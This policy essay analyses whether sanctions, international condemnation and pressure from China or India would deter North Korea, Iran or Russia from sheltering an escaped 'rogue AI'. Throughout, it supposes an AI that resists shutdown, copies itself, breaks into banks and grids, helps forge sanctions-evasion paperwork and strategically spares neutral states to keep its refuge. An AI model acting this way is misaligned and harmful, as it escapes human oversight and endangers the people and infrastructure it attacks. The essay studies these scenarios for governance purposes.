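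Miller's result has other possible explanations. States that depend on the United States often have American forces defending them, so they have less need for a bomb. Supplier countries also tightened their controls on nuclear exports during the 1970s. Miller's measure of dependence includes security, so it cannot isolate the effect of losing trade. Specialists have nonetheless received the argument well. ISSF, a forum for security scholars, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

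The political scientist Daniel Drezner explained in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) why enemies in particular concede so little. His evidence includes statistical tests on past cases and a study of Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics. A government that expects more conflict with the state sanctioning it has reason to hold out, because giving in would strengthen its opponent for the next dispute and suggest that more pressure will bring more concessions. A friendly state worries less about these risks. Governments are still quicker to sanction enemies than friends, even though they gain less from it. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner also argued that the threat of sanctions often succeeds before anyone imposes them.

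Both men's work partly supports the idea that heavily sanctioned states would willingly host a rogue AI. North Korea and Iran are the kind of insulated regime that Miller expects to go ahead despite a threat. Russia differs because its heaviest sanctions followed an invasion, but it too accepted penalties that would have frightened many governments. Threatening these three with slightly more of the same sanctions probably wouldn't deter them.

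However, their record concerns particular offences. North Korea endured sanctions to keep a weapon that it controls and that protects its leaders. It might not endure an equal loss to host an AI that could turn on them. None of these states has yet begun hosting, and Miller found that threats work best before a programme starts. A regime can refuse an AI's offer in private without appearing to give way to Washington. Handing over an AI after months of public threats would be much more humiliating, and Drezner's reasoning suggests that an enemy of Washington would resist doing so.

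It also matters who makes the threat. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller measured dependence on the United States, but North Korea depends on China and hardly at all on the United States. If his reasoning holds for other powerful states, which his data do not cover, a Chinese threat could deter Pyongyang where an American one would fail. It might even work after hosting had begun. Miller concluded from studies of Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat can stop an existing nuclear programme if the state is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. A North Korean leader who hosted an AI because he expected China to tolerate it could be in that position.

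### Full lists and loose enforcement

Sanctions on North Korea, Iran and Russia have not reached their ceiling. North Korea and Iran are closest to the legal limit, but the UN has never banned Iranian oil exports or all oil sales to North Korea. Both could also lose income without any new sanctions, because they earn money that existing rules already forbid, or that they could not earn if foreign banks and governments obeyed American demands. Russia could face both new sanctions and further losses, because most countries have never sanctioned it and its reserves are still intact.

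It is less certain that these possible losses would deter a state from hosting. The Security Council might act against North Korea if China and Russia feared the AI enough to vote for new sanctions, but Russia would veto any resolution against itself. Outside the Council, the most painful measures need either Chinese cooperation or a willingness to hurt Chinese banks. Western governments could threaten large losses, but a regime might reasonably bet that they would not carry out the threat.

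Sanctioning states can also use relief as leverage, since a heavily sanctioned state has more to gain from it than a state under no sanctions. Miller (2019) listed "prompt and meaningful" relief after a bargain among several steps that together would make sanctions more likely to stay useful against nuclear programmes. To speed up relief, he suggested export credits and clearer rules for companies that want to return. Without such measures, firms may stay away even after the sanctions end, and the promise of relief loses its value.

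A rogue AI could weaken sanctions enforcement. Arnold reports that North Korea and Iran already use AI models to help evade sanctions. Such systems can forge bank statements and ship registrations in bulk and do the paperwork for networks of shell companies. He expects autonomous agents to run whole evasion schemes. His research dates from 2025, and some of it is forecast. Banks and governments can also use AI to find forgeries. But if the sheltered AI is better at hiding payments than the banks are at finding them, the state could lose less to sanctions after hosting it than before.

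## What condemnation costs a state already condemned

The argument's first premise groups condemnation with sanctions, but a state can suffer either one without the other. Sanctions deprive a state of money or goods, while condemnation, or opprobrium, lowers its standing. Other governments say publicly that the state has behaved unacceptably, and they respect and trust it less afterwards. Brazil voted in March 2022 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine but kept buying Russian fertiliser.

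In an essay for Public Seminar, the political scientist Rochelle Terman calls shaming a "degradation penalty", Dan Kahan's term for a punishment that lowers an offender's status in a community. Lowering a state's status may take more than harsh words. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) counts a state as fully stigmatised only when others label and stereotype it, set themselves apart from it, and then treat it worse.

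### How a loss of standing hurts

A condemned state can lose votes it needs. In October 2023 Russia tried to return to the UN Human Rights Council, from which the General Assembly had suspended it the year before. In a secret ballot for two seats, Russia won 83 votes, while Bulgaria won 160 and Albania 123.

Losing a vote can also frighten off partners. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) describes earlier research on the UN's former Commission on Human Rights. When the Commission condemned a government, outsiders learned that it had a poor record and too few friends to block the vote, and international lenders took this as a sign of weakness. Condemnation can do little more of that harm to the three states through development loans. North Korea does not belong to the World Bank, and the bank stopped its programmes in Russia in 2022.

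Foreign criticism may also weaken a government at home, if citizens or officials come to share it. A state with a bad reputation gets less benefit of the doubt in later disputes. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, the British prime minister cited Russia's record of state-sponsored assassinations as one reason to blame Moscow, and more than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats.

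A state known to host a rogue AI would constantly be suspected of attacks that its AI had not carried out. If a power grid failed somewhere, few governments would believe the host's denials, and it could be punished for the failure. The three states have already lost most of this trust, so they have less left to lose by hosting. But their reputation also means other governments would act against them on weaker evidence, which raises the probability of detection in the rule for hosting.

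### Why outcasts might be immune

Adler-Nissen distinguishes three ways states manage stigma. West Germany accepted the judgment of others after 1945 and worked to regain their respect. Austria denied that it deserved the stigma when fourteen EU governments cut bilateral contacts in 2000 over a far-right party in its ruling coalition. The governments lifted the measures after seven months, with the party still in office. Cuba embraced its exclusion and used it against the United States.

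Of Adler-Nissen's three cases, Cuba best supports the view that outcast states are immune to condemnation. The United States had Cuba expelled from the Organization of American States in 1962 and pressed its allies to stop trading with the island. Cuba's leaders presented their defiance as a source of pride and won admirers in Latin America. By 2009 the UN General Assembly was condemning the American embargo by 187 votes to 3, and Adler-Nissen concludes that Washington had made itself the transgressor. But she chose her three cases because they roughly fit her three strategies, so they cannot show how often defiance succeeds. She also argues that defiance takes economic strength or political allies. Cuba had the support of the Soviet Union and later of left-wing Latin American governments, so a state that offended its last allies could not follow its example.

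*The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman 2023) draws on cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies to explain why criticism from enemies in particular achieves so little. A government that gives way to a friend protects a valuable relationship, but it has no such relationship with a rival and can dismiss the rival's criticism as an attempt to hurt it. The government may even benefit from defiance. In Uganda, one of Terman's cases, a bill against homosexuality proposed in 2009 became a symbol of national independence after Western governments denounced it and suspended aid.

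Russia's law against "gay propaganda", passed before the 2014 Winter Olympics, seems to have had a similar effect. According to Aloisi's 2024 review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, the dispute strengthened Vladimir Putin's hold on power. Terman goes further in the CISAC interview *State shaming often ineffective*, suggesting that Putin probably promoted the law because he expected Western condemnation and could benefit from it.

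The best numbers come from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which each member state answers recommendations from the others about its human rights record. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations. Governments accepted 96 percent of the mildest but only 56 percent of those that asked them to change their behaviour. Among recommendations of similar subject and severity, governments more often accepted those from strategic partners. Partners were also gentler critics, so the criticism governments were most likely to accept was the least common. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, though. By one count Terman and Voeten cite, governments had at least partly carried out 48 percent of accepted recommendations within two and a half years, and 19 percent of the rest.

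Criticism from a rival can also make citizens think better of their own state's record. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) found at least 228 separate instances of foreign human rights pressure reported in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, between 1979 and 2011. The newspaper mostly reported criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense. In a survey experiment, Chinese citizens who read American criticism of women's rights in China became more likely to think those rights were good enough, and less willing to sign petitions for improvement. The same criticism from the African Union had no effect. The backlash also disappeared when respondents learned that the Americans were criticising the government and not the country as a whole.

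Hendrix and Wong's *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty* (2012), however, reports that autocracies are more sensitive to shaming than democracies are, because citizens of autocracies have few domestic sources of information about abuses. Gruffydd-Jones's evidence weakens that explanation, since a government that controls the news can choose which criticism its people hear. North Korea controls the news more tightly than China does.

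Nearly all of this research concerns how governments treat their own people, and hosting a rogue AI is a different kind of offence. *Backlash against human rights shaming* (Snyder 2019) links backlash especially to outsiders who seem to condemn local social practices. Sheltering escaped AI systems is not a social custom in Iran, but a government could still present the AI as a national achievement that jealous foreigners want to take away, much as North Korea presents its nuclear weapons. American condemnation would then probably help that government.

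### The audiences they court

There is a strong case that Western condemnation does no further harm to heavily sanctioned states. But these governments also seek approval from countries that are neither allies nor enemies, and Russia has worked hardest for it. The votes on Ukraine show how much of that approval Russia has kept.

| Date | Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
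| March 2022 | Russian withdrawal from Ukraine | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| April 2022 | Suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| October 2022 | Rejecting the annexation of four regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| November 2022 | Reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
| February 2023 | Withdrawal and a lasting peace | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| February 2025 | Withdrawal and a lasting peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| November 2026 | Human rights in occupied territory | 77 | 17 | 73 |

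The full General Assembly held all of these votes except the last, which took place in its Third Committee. LB.ua's *Більшість держав-членів ООН не підтримали проєкт резолюції щодо ситуації з правами людини* (2026) gives the committee's count.

The resolutions asked for different things, so the first column does not show a steady collapse. Many governments would vote to defend Ukraine's borders but not to punish Russia. China, for example, abstained in March 2022 but voted against suspending Russia the next month. In February 2025 the United States voted against Ukraine's text. Human rights resolutions have always drawn less support. In December 2021, before the full invasion, a narrower version about Crimea passed by 65 votes to 25. Compared with that vote, Russia's standing is now somewhat worse, though dozens of governments still decline to take sides.

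Russia works to keep other governments neutral. In the same committee that November, its annual resolution against the glorification of Nazism passed by 117 votes to 53, according to Sputnik's *Russian Foreign Ministry Welcomes UN Vote on Resolution Combating Neo-Nazism* (2026). A Russian diplomat welcomed the "positive" trend and hoped for more votes in the full Assembly. Other governments risk little by supporting such a text, but they are less helpful when Russia asks for more. In September 2026, Russia tried to have the occupied Ukrainian territories removed from the Assembly's agenda. 24 Канал's *Россия провалила голосование в ООН по вопросу о оккупации украинских территорий* (2026) reported that only Russia voted for the motion.

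BRICS, a group that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and has since grown, serves the same purpose. Russia invited dozens of governments to the group's summit in Kazan in October 2024, and the UN secretary-general came too. The leaders neither endorsed nor condemned the war. Putin joined the July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro by video because of the international warrant for his arrest. At that summit, the members condemned attacks on Russian railways.

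Iran joined BRICS in January 2024, six months after it joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia and India. The BRICS Rio declaration condemned the June 2025 strikes on Iran, though it did not name Israel or the United States. No BRICS member went to war for Iran, but the Iranian government's years of seeking membership suggest that it still cared about its standing.

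Even North Korea seeks the company of other governments. Kim Jong Un stood beside Xi Jinping and Putin at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, and a month later the Chinese premier and the leaders of Vietnam and Laos attended a parade in Pyongyang. North Korea also criticizes other states in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. Jang and Woo (2025), in *Who gets picked on and why*, count about 120 recommendations from it since 2008, including a demand that Australia end "deep-rooted racism". North Korea tended to praise countries that vote as it does in the General Assembly, and to shame those that vote differently or have sanctioned it. Issuing recommendations takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that Pyongyang values the UN's good opinion. It does show that North Korea treats friends and enemies differently when it criticizes them, and it presumably also notices whether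 criticism of its own conduct comes from a friend or an enemy.

### Whether hosting would offend new critics

Deschide.md's *Nici SUA, nici China pe lista semnatarilor* lists the 46 countries that signed a statement with the EU in October 2026 condemning Russia's war and Iranian and North Korean military support for it. All are in Europe except Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. If the same countries signed a similar statement about one of these three states hosting a rogue AI, the host would lose almost nothing, because they already condemn it.

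If a government sheltered an AI that attacked only American and European companies, many neutral governments would treat this as one more quarrel between the West and its enemies, and abstain. But an AI that broke into banks, hospitals and power grids wherever it found a weakness would also harm India, Brazil and China, which would give them their own reason to object, whatever they thought of Washington. China already says publicly that AI must remain under human control.

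Two cyberattacks that the United States attributes to North Korea allow a rough check on this reasoning. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures was aimed at one company in California. WannaCry, in May 2017, locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, including machines at Russia's interior ministry and at Chinese universities. Yet the wider damage brought North Korea hardly any new critics. When the United States publicly blamed North Korea that December, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan joined it, but China and Russia did not.

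Neutral states might react more strongly to a rogue AI than they did to WannaCry. The worst of WannaCry was over within days, and the accusation came seven months later and relied on Western intelligence. By then, governments had little to gain from confronting Pyongyang. An AI still operating in their networks would remain a danger, and condemning its host might help stop it. The response to North Korea's nuclear tests is a more encouraging precedent, because China and Russia voted for sanctions when they thought the tests harmed their own security.

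Beijing is unlikely to accept an American claim that a data centre in North Korea is behind an attack on Chinese banks unless its own investigators reach the same conclusion. Even then, it might complain only in private. Terman and Voeten found that states soften their criticism of partners, so a count of public statements could miss the criticism that mattered most to the host.

The three states also differ in how much wider condemnation would hurt them. Russia has cultivated dozens of neutral governments and could lose votes, summit guests and sympathy in many places at once. North Korea has far fewer friends, and disapproval from most of the world would change little for it unless Beijing also disapproved.

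The AI's behaviour could decide which of the two hypothetical cases a host ends up in. A system that wanted to keep its refuge would have good reason to leave neutral countries' networks alone, or to offer those countries help. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Brazil and India are among the governments that use Agent-4. Governments in that position would be slow to condemn Russia or Iran for doing the same.

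## The trading partners they still have

North Korea, Iran and Russia lost most of their Western customers to sanctions and now depend on a few buyers elsewhere, chiefly China. If China stopped trading with a state that hosted a rogue AI, that would probably hurt the state more than any new American or European sanction could. The four-premise argument therefore works only if China, and in Russia's case India as well, would keep trading with a host.

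### How much each state depends on its partners

China accounted for 98.2 percent of North Korea's recorded trade in 2025, according to KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency (cited in The Korea Times, *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025*, July 2026). North Korea exported $469 million of goods that year and imported $2.66 billion. Its trade with China reached $1.5 billion in the first half of 2026, almost 20 percent more than a year earlier (RYT9, *การค้าเกาหลีเหนือ-จีนพุ่งสูงสุดนับตั้งแต่ปี 60*, July 2026). In September alone it was $299 million (Sokolin, *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening*, October 2026).

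KOTRA's figures leave out most of what North Korea sells to Russia, because KOTRA relies heavily on other countries' customs data and Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022. Sputnik's *朝鲜去年对华贸易占比高达98.2%* (2026), which uses KOTRA's data, lists North Korea's main trading partners after China as Vietnam, Tanzania, India and Zimbabwe. Russia is not on that list, although it has bought North Korean shells and missiles since 2023 and has paid for North Korean troops since late 2024.

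Estimates of what Russia pays North Korea vary widely. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Has Reaped $13Bln From Military Aid to Russia* (May 2026) cites a South Korean intelligence estimate of $13 billion over three years and puts payments for troops at more than $600 million. The Insider's *North Korea supplied Russia with military aid worth up to $14.6 billion* reports a state-funded Seoul institute's estimate of $7.67 billion to $14.4 billion for August 2023 to December 2025. ZN.UA's *Bloomberg* (August 2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of up to $22 billion. Even the low end of the Seoul institute's range is about $3.2 billion a year, nearly seven times North Korea's total recorded exports.

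The institute believes that Russia paid 80 to 96 percent of this in military technology and components. These help North Korea build weapons, but they can't replace the fuel, plastics and cooking oil it imports almost entirely from China. Russia may also need fewer shells when the war in Ukraine ends. North Korea therefore depends on China a little less than the 98.2 percent suggests, though this may be temporary.

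Russia relies on China and India to buy its crude oil. Between December 2022 and August 2026, China bought 50 percent of Russia's crude exports and India 37 percent, according to an analysis for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (Wickenden and Levi, 2026, *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). No other buyer took more than 5 percent. In October 2026, China spent 10.7 billion euros on Russian fossil fuels and India 6.4 billion, the highest monthly totals for both since the centre's data began in January 2022 (centre figures reported in Sharma, 2026, *India's Russian fossil fuel imports at record high of €6.4 billion*).

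For several years before the 2026 war, China bought roughly 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025, according to *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* (Gornall, October 2026). By September, the American blockade had cut that flow to about a third. For now, China has much less Iranian trade it could threaten to cut off.

Except in Russia's case, the partners depend far less on these three states than the states depend on them. North Korea accounts for about a two-thousandth of China's goods trade. Before the war, Iran supplied at most about 13 percent of China's seaborne crude, according to the tanker-tracking company Kpler, cited in Business Standard's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil* (November 2026). Russia supplied about a quarter of China's oil imports between January and October 2026, according to a Reuters figure cited in UA.News' *India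 and China Purchased Record Amounts of Russian Oil in 2026* (2026). It also supplied 35 percent of India's oil imports in November, according to TASS's *Oil supplies from Russia to India reach 1.75 mln barrels per day* (2026). China could stop trading with North Korea at almost no commercial cost, but giving up Russian oil would be expensive for China and India, so Russia's partners are the least likely to leave.

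### China's turn against North Korea

China has punished a client state before. North Korea tested two nuclear weapons in 2016, then another in 2017 along with its first intercontinental missiles. China voted for each of the UN sanctions resolutions that followed, but was slow to enforce them at first. The March 2016 resolution still allowed coal purchases that supported North Koreans' livelihoods, and Chinese imports of North Korean coal rose that year. The Security Council capped the coal trade in November 2016 and banned it in August 2017.

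North Korea's recorded exports then fell 86 percent, from $1.772 billion in 2017 to $243 million in 2018, according to KOTRA figures that Sputnik published in July 2026. Nearly all of those exports had gone to China, so the collapse could not have happened without Chinese customs officers enforcing the sanctions. But the full effect on trade came about two years after the nuclear test of January 2016. If China took as long to act against a state hosting a rogue AI, the AI might deliver what it had promised the regime well before the trade stopped.

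Part of the drop has lasted. Recorded exports fell further, to $82 million in 2021, but largely because North Korea closed its own borders during the pandemic. In 2025 they were still only about a quarter of the 2017 level, and 44 percent of them were processed feathers and down. *코트라 "지난해 북한 무역 16% 증가* (조, 2026), a VOA report, cites a finding by the National Committee on North Korea, an American organisation, that the country has moved from banned coal to minerals the sanctions do not cover, such as tungsten. If China had abandoned the sanctions, North Korea would probably be selling coal openly again.

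Customs data cover only the trade that officials report. The UN Panel of Experts relayed an estimate that North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, much of it by transfer to Chinese barges. The coal was worth about $370 million, more than North Korea's entire recorded exports for 2018. According to a South Korean research institute cited in VOA's *KIEP "북중 교역 회복에도 무역적자 심화…북한 경제 취약성 여전* (March 2026), the central government in Beijing officially keeps to the sanctions, while local governments along the border are gradually reviving trade of doubtful legality. Chinese enforcement against a state hosting a rogue AI could weaken in the same way, without Beijing announcing a change of policy.

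Beijing's attitude softened as the danger of war receded. In the spring of 2018 Kim Jong Un announced a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests and made his first visit to Beijing as leader. On the day he met Donald Trump in Singapore that June, the Chinese foreign ministry suggested that the Security Council could adjust the sanctions. In December 2019 China and Russia circulated a draft resolution to relax them. China's relations with the United States also worsened over those years, which gave it less reason to help the Americans. By June 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang for the first time in seven years, the two governments were openly rebuilding their alliance.

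China had several reasons to act in 2017, which are hard to separate because they coincided. The tests harmed its security. The largest one shook buildings in Chinese towns. The missile threat led the United States to install a missile defence system in South Korea, and Beijing feared the system's radar could see into China. Trump was threatening war. The US Treasury also cut off one small Chinese bank from the American financial system, and Beijing had to consider whether larger banks would be next.

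If its own security mattered most to China, it would have at least as strong a reason to act against a rogue AI that threatened its networks or government. If American pressure mattered more, China's response would depend on how much Washington was willing to risk and what else the two governments were arguing about.

China also kept sending North Korea oil. Beijing resisted a complete ban, and the Security Council instead capped crude deliveries at four million barrels a year, roughly what China was thought to be supplying already. Beijing was willing to eliminate most of North Korea's export income but not to risk bringing down the government. North Korea had no other country to turn to in 2017, since Russia voted for the same sanctions. Today Russia could replace some Chinese oil and grain, so an embargo by China alone would hurt less.

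### What made Indian refiners buy less

Russia sold more to India after it invaded Ukraine. Western buyers left, Russia offered discounts, and its share of India's crude imports rose from under 1 percent to nearly 40 percent, according to NDTV's *India's Russian Oil Imports Fall By A Third*. India's refiners did not treat the war as a reason to stop buying, and their government did not make them stop. They later bought less after the cost and risk of buying changed.

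American tariffs had a modest effect at first. On 27 August 2025 Washington added a 25 percent penalty tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. Russia still supplied 33.5 percent of India's imported oil in October and 36.6 percent in November, down from a peak of 44.4 percent in June, according to The Federal's *After November surge, India's Russian oil imports set to ease but persist* (2025). The tariff fell on Indian exporters in general while the refiners kept the discount, which may explain why it changed the refiners' behaviour so little.

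The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, which took effect on 21 November 2025, put the refiners themselves at risk. Reliance Industries, India's largest private refiner, halted its purchases, as did several others. Nayara Energy, which Rosneft partly owns, carried on because European sanctions had already cut off most of its other supplies. An executive at a state-run refinery said that the government had given no instruction about Russian oil and that his company wanted "the least risky oil" (Mathur, 2025, *India's crude oil loadings from Russia dip, but robust in December*). Russian sellers had raised their discount from nearly $2 a barrel to over $5, but the company was still buying only a limited amount, through suppliers not under sanctions.

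Kpler's estimates of what happened next appear in NDTV, UA.News' *India has cut back on Russian oil purchases* (2026), Business Standard's *India cuts Russian oil imports as refiners diversify crude oil sourcing* and TASS.

| Period | Indian imports from Russia, barrels a day | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.8 million | Refiners stock up before the sanctions deadline | NDTV |
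| After 21 November 2025 | 1.27 million | Sanctions in force | NDTV |
| February 2026 | 1.05 million | Last month before the war disrupts Gulf supplies | UA.News |
| March 2026 | Over 2 million | Blockade of the Strait of Hormuz | UA.News |
| July 2026 | 2.8 million | Record purchases | Business Standard |
| September 2026 | 1.87 million | Gulf supplies recovering | Business Standard |
| October 2026 | 2.05 million | Gulf supplies recovering | Business Standard |
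| November 2026 | 1.65 to 1.75 million | Gulf oil cheaper than Russian | Business Standard, TASS |

India's imports of Russian oil fell by about 40 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Sanctions were one cause, but India was also negotiating with Washington to remove US tariffs, as UNN's *Russian oil is losing ground in one of its biggest markets* (2026) points out. Then the war on Iran cut off oil from the Gulf, Washington temporarily relaxed its sanctions on Russian oil, and India's purchases more than doubled.

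These sales of Russian oil fell by about 40 percent again between July and November 2026, about the same proportion as sanctions and trade talks had cut them the winter before. This time the main cause was ordinary competition. Saudi and Iraqi oil had become cheaper than Russian oil, shipping from Russia cost more, and Ukrainian drone attacks made deliveries less reliable. A new American law would have allowed tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas, but Trump waived them in October, days before they were due to start, according to The Tribune's *Trump waives Russia-related US sanctions that threatened 100% tariffs on India, China* (2026). Financial Express' *Donald Trump waives tariffs on Russian oil buyers* (2026) adds that he can restore the penalties, so refiners may still have taken that risk into account.

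China's independent refiners treat Iran in much the same way. After the blockade stopped most Iranian cargoes, they bought up to 20 million barrels from Iraq. ABP Live's *Iran Uses Chinese Ports And Storage Tanks* describes a leaked letter, obtained by the exile broadcaster Iran International, in which an Iranian official claims that Beijing secretly gave Iran the use of port facilities. The official also complains that, even before the war, China was demanding larger discounts and refusing to raise its refiners' import quotas. The claims rest on one outlet's document, but they make commercial sense. Isolation forces a state to sell cheaply, so buyers can profit from that isolation as long as they can still get the oil.

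Buyers of Russian and Iranian oil would be unlikely to leave merely because the seller's government had sheltered an AI, and they might even get better prices. Their purchases would change if the United States made them choose between the host's oil and the American financial system, or if the AI itself disrupted their business. But India's purchases of Russian oil are weak evidence of what New Delhi would do if it felt threatened, because Russia's war never endangered India. Indian refiners could treat those purchases as a business decision, but they would no longer control that decision if a rogue AI were inside India's power grid.

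### Chinese and Indian policy on uncontrolled AI

China officially treats loss of control over AI as a serious risk. Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, warns that future systems might acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize power from people, which is close to the meaning of rogue AI used here. A second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

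The framework gives guidance on developing and using AI but does not commit Beijing to do anything about a system in another country. Chinese companies continue to build more capable models, and governments have diplomatic reasons to sound responsible. Still, the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China can challenge it. An AI that could organise people, move money and resist shutdown would be a danger to the Party wherever its servers were.

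The United States and China have begun to discuss such dangers directly. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At their summit in Washington that week, Xi and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and says the next round will be in November.

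US Treasury Secretary Bessent said AI talks with China could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports both statements. Neither man said what the two countries would do if a third state protected an uncontrollable AI agent.

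By mid-November the US-China dialogue had produced plans but no public agreement on how to respond to a rogue AI. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and confirmed that they had agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to take this further, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had held technical talks on safeguards but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

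Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

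A working channel between American and Chinese specialists could still make a difference to a host state. If the specialists had been comparing evidence from the first day of the WannaCry attack, China would have found it harder to dismiss Washington's accusation against North Korea. Washington could also use the channel to ask China privately to act, which Beijing might find easier to agree to than a public demand.

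India has given the problem less attention. It joined China, the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which mentions unintended problems of control. The Indian government's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, also list loss of control as a risk, but they rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. India has no known policy on states that shelter rogue AI. It has long kept good relations with both Moscow and Washington, so it would probably wait for evidence of harm to India before taking a side.

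### Whether a hosted AI would move Beijing

A rogue AI could give China a stronger reason to act than North Korea's nuclear tests did. The bombs were never meant for Chinese cities, and Beijing could expect Kim to control them. A rogue AI by definition obeys no government, so Beijing could not rely on a promise from Kim that it would leave China alone.

China could also restrict North Korea's internet access and hardware imports without cutting off its food or oil. North Korea reaches the internet through a Chinese state company and, since October 2017, a Russian one. Large shipments of AI chips, generators and cooling equipment would probably have to cross the Chinese or Russian border. If Beijing stopped those shipments and closed its internet connection, North Korea would be much less useful to an AI trying to work for customers abroad or copy itself elsewhere. Moscow would have to do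 the same, though, or the AI could use the Russian connection.

Evidence that a state was hosting a rogue AI would be harder to obtain than evidence of North Korea's nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017. Seismic stations around the world recorded those tests within minutes, and North Korea announced them. A regime that hosted an AI could deny it, or claim that the system was its own and fully under control.

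Even if Beijing had good evidence that North Korea was hosting a rogue AI, it might fear the country's collapse more than its misconduct. A collapse could send refugees into northeastern China, leave nuclear weapons unguarded and bring American troops up to the border. China's refusal to cut off oil in 2017 is good evidence that this fear limits what it will do. A North Korean leader who understood this could host an AI and expect to lose some export income but not his fuel supply.

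That limit still leaves room for considerable pressure. China cut off most of North Korea's legal export trade in 2018, and the government survived. Blocking chips and internet access would carry even less risk of collapse. The fear of collapse could even push Beijing to act early, since if the North Korean state fell while sheltering a powerful AI, both the AI and the country's nuclear warheads would be left unguarded.

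Beijing might also want the AI's abilities for itself. McGuire describes China as behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. If the escaped system came from an American laboratory and outperformed every Chinese model, some officials would see a chance to close the gap. They might protect the host in return for access, or ask for a copy of the weights.

But even if China wanted the AI, it might not want North Korea to have it. With a more capable AI than China's, North Korea would need China less and might use the system to break into Chinese networks. China could use its control over trade to demand that North Korea hand over the AI, which would deprive the regime of most of what it had hoped to gain. Chinese officials would also have to believe they could control a system that had already escaped its developers. If the AI preferred Chinese protection, it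 could approach China directly, in which case China would be the host and North Korea's willingness would hardly matter.

Of the sanctioned states, Russia would be the hardest for China to pressure. China buys a quarter of its oil from Russia, shares a border of more than 4,000 kilometres with it and values it as a partner against the United States. Russia could also offer China cheaper energy or some of the AI's work. If Russia hosted the AI, China might accept a promise that the AI would stay out of Chinese networks, and keep buying oil until the promise was broken.

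## Oil revenue

Besides a willing buyer, a sanctioned oil exporter needs a way to deliver the oil and get the money home. Iran has spent years working out how to do both. A tanker usually loads at Kharg Island, which handles 90 percent of Iran's crude exports, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Ships normally broadcast their identity and position through a radio system called AIS, but the tanker's crew switches it off or makes it report a false location. Tankers that hide their position or ownership to carry sanctioned oil are known as the shadow fleet. The tanker often pumps its cargo into a second ship off Malaysia, and new paperwork gives the oil a different country of origin. The second ship then delivers it to one of China's small independent refineries, or "teapots". These do most of their business inside China, so losing access to American banks would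 hurt them much less than it would hurt a state oil company.

This arrangement costs Iran money in discounts and middlemen's fees, and it delays payment. Late in 2025, traders reported discounts of about $8 to $10 a barrel, when Brent crude, the world benchmark, was in the low $60s. Iran was therefore giving up roughly a seventh of the price before paying any fees. The money typically reaches Iran one or two months after the ship unloads in China, according to Kpler's *Iran's blockade trilemma* (August 2026).

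Sanctioning a ship doesn't necessarily stop it from operating. The tanker Ujala, which the United States sanctioned in 2024, has made five deliveries of Iranian naphtha, a partly refined oil product, to the United Arab Emirates since the war began in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an investigation that Hindustan Times republished as *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*.

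The same investigation cites an American government estimate that Iran earned $48 billion from crude oil and condensate (a light oil that comes up with natural gas) in 2025. That is probably too high. Infrastructure Brief quotes an International Energy Agency (IEA) report that put Iranian loadings late that year at about 1.9 million barrels a day. If Iran sold that much all year, $48 billion works out at about $69 a barrel, close to the average price of Brent crude with no discount. Even with a discount of a seventh, Iran would have earned about $41 billion.

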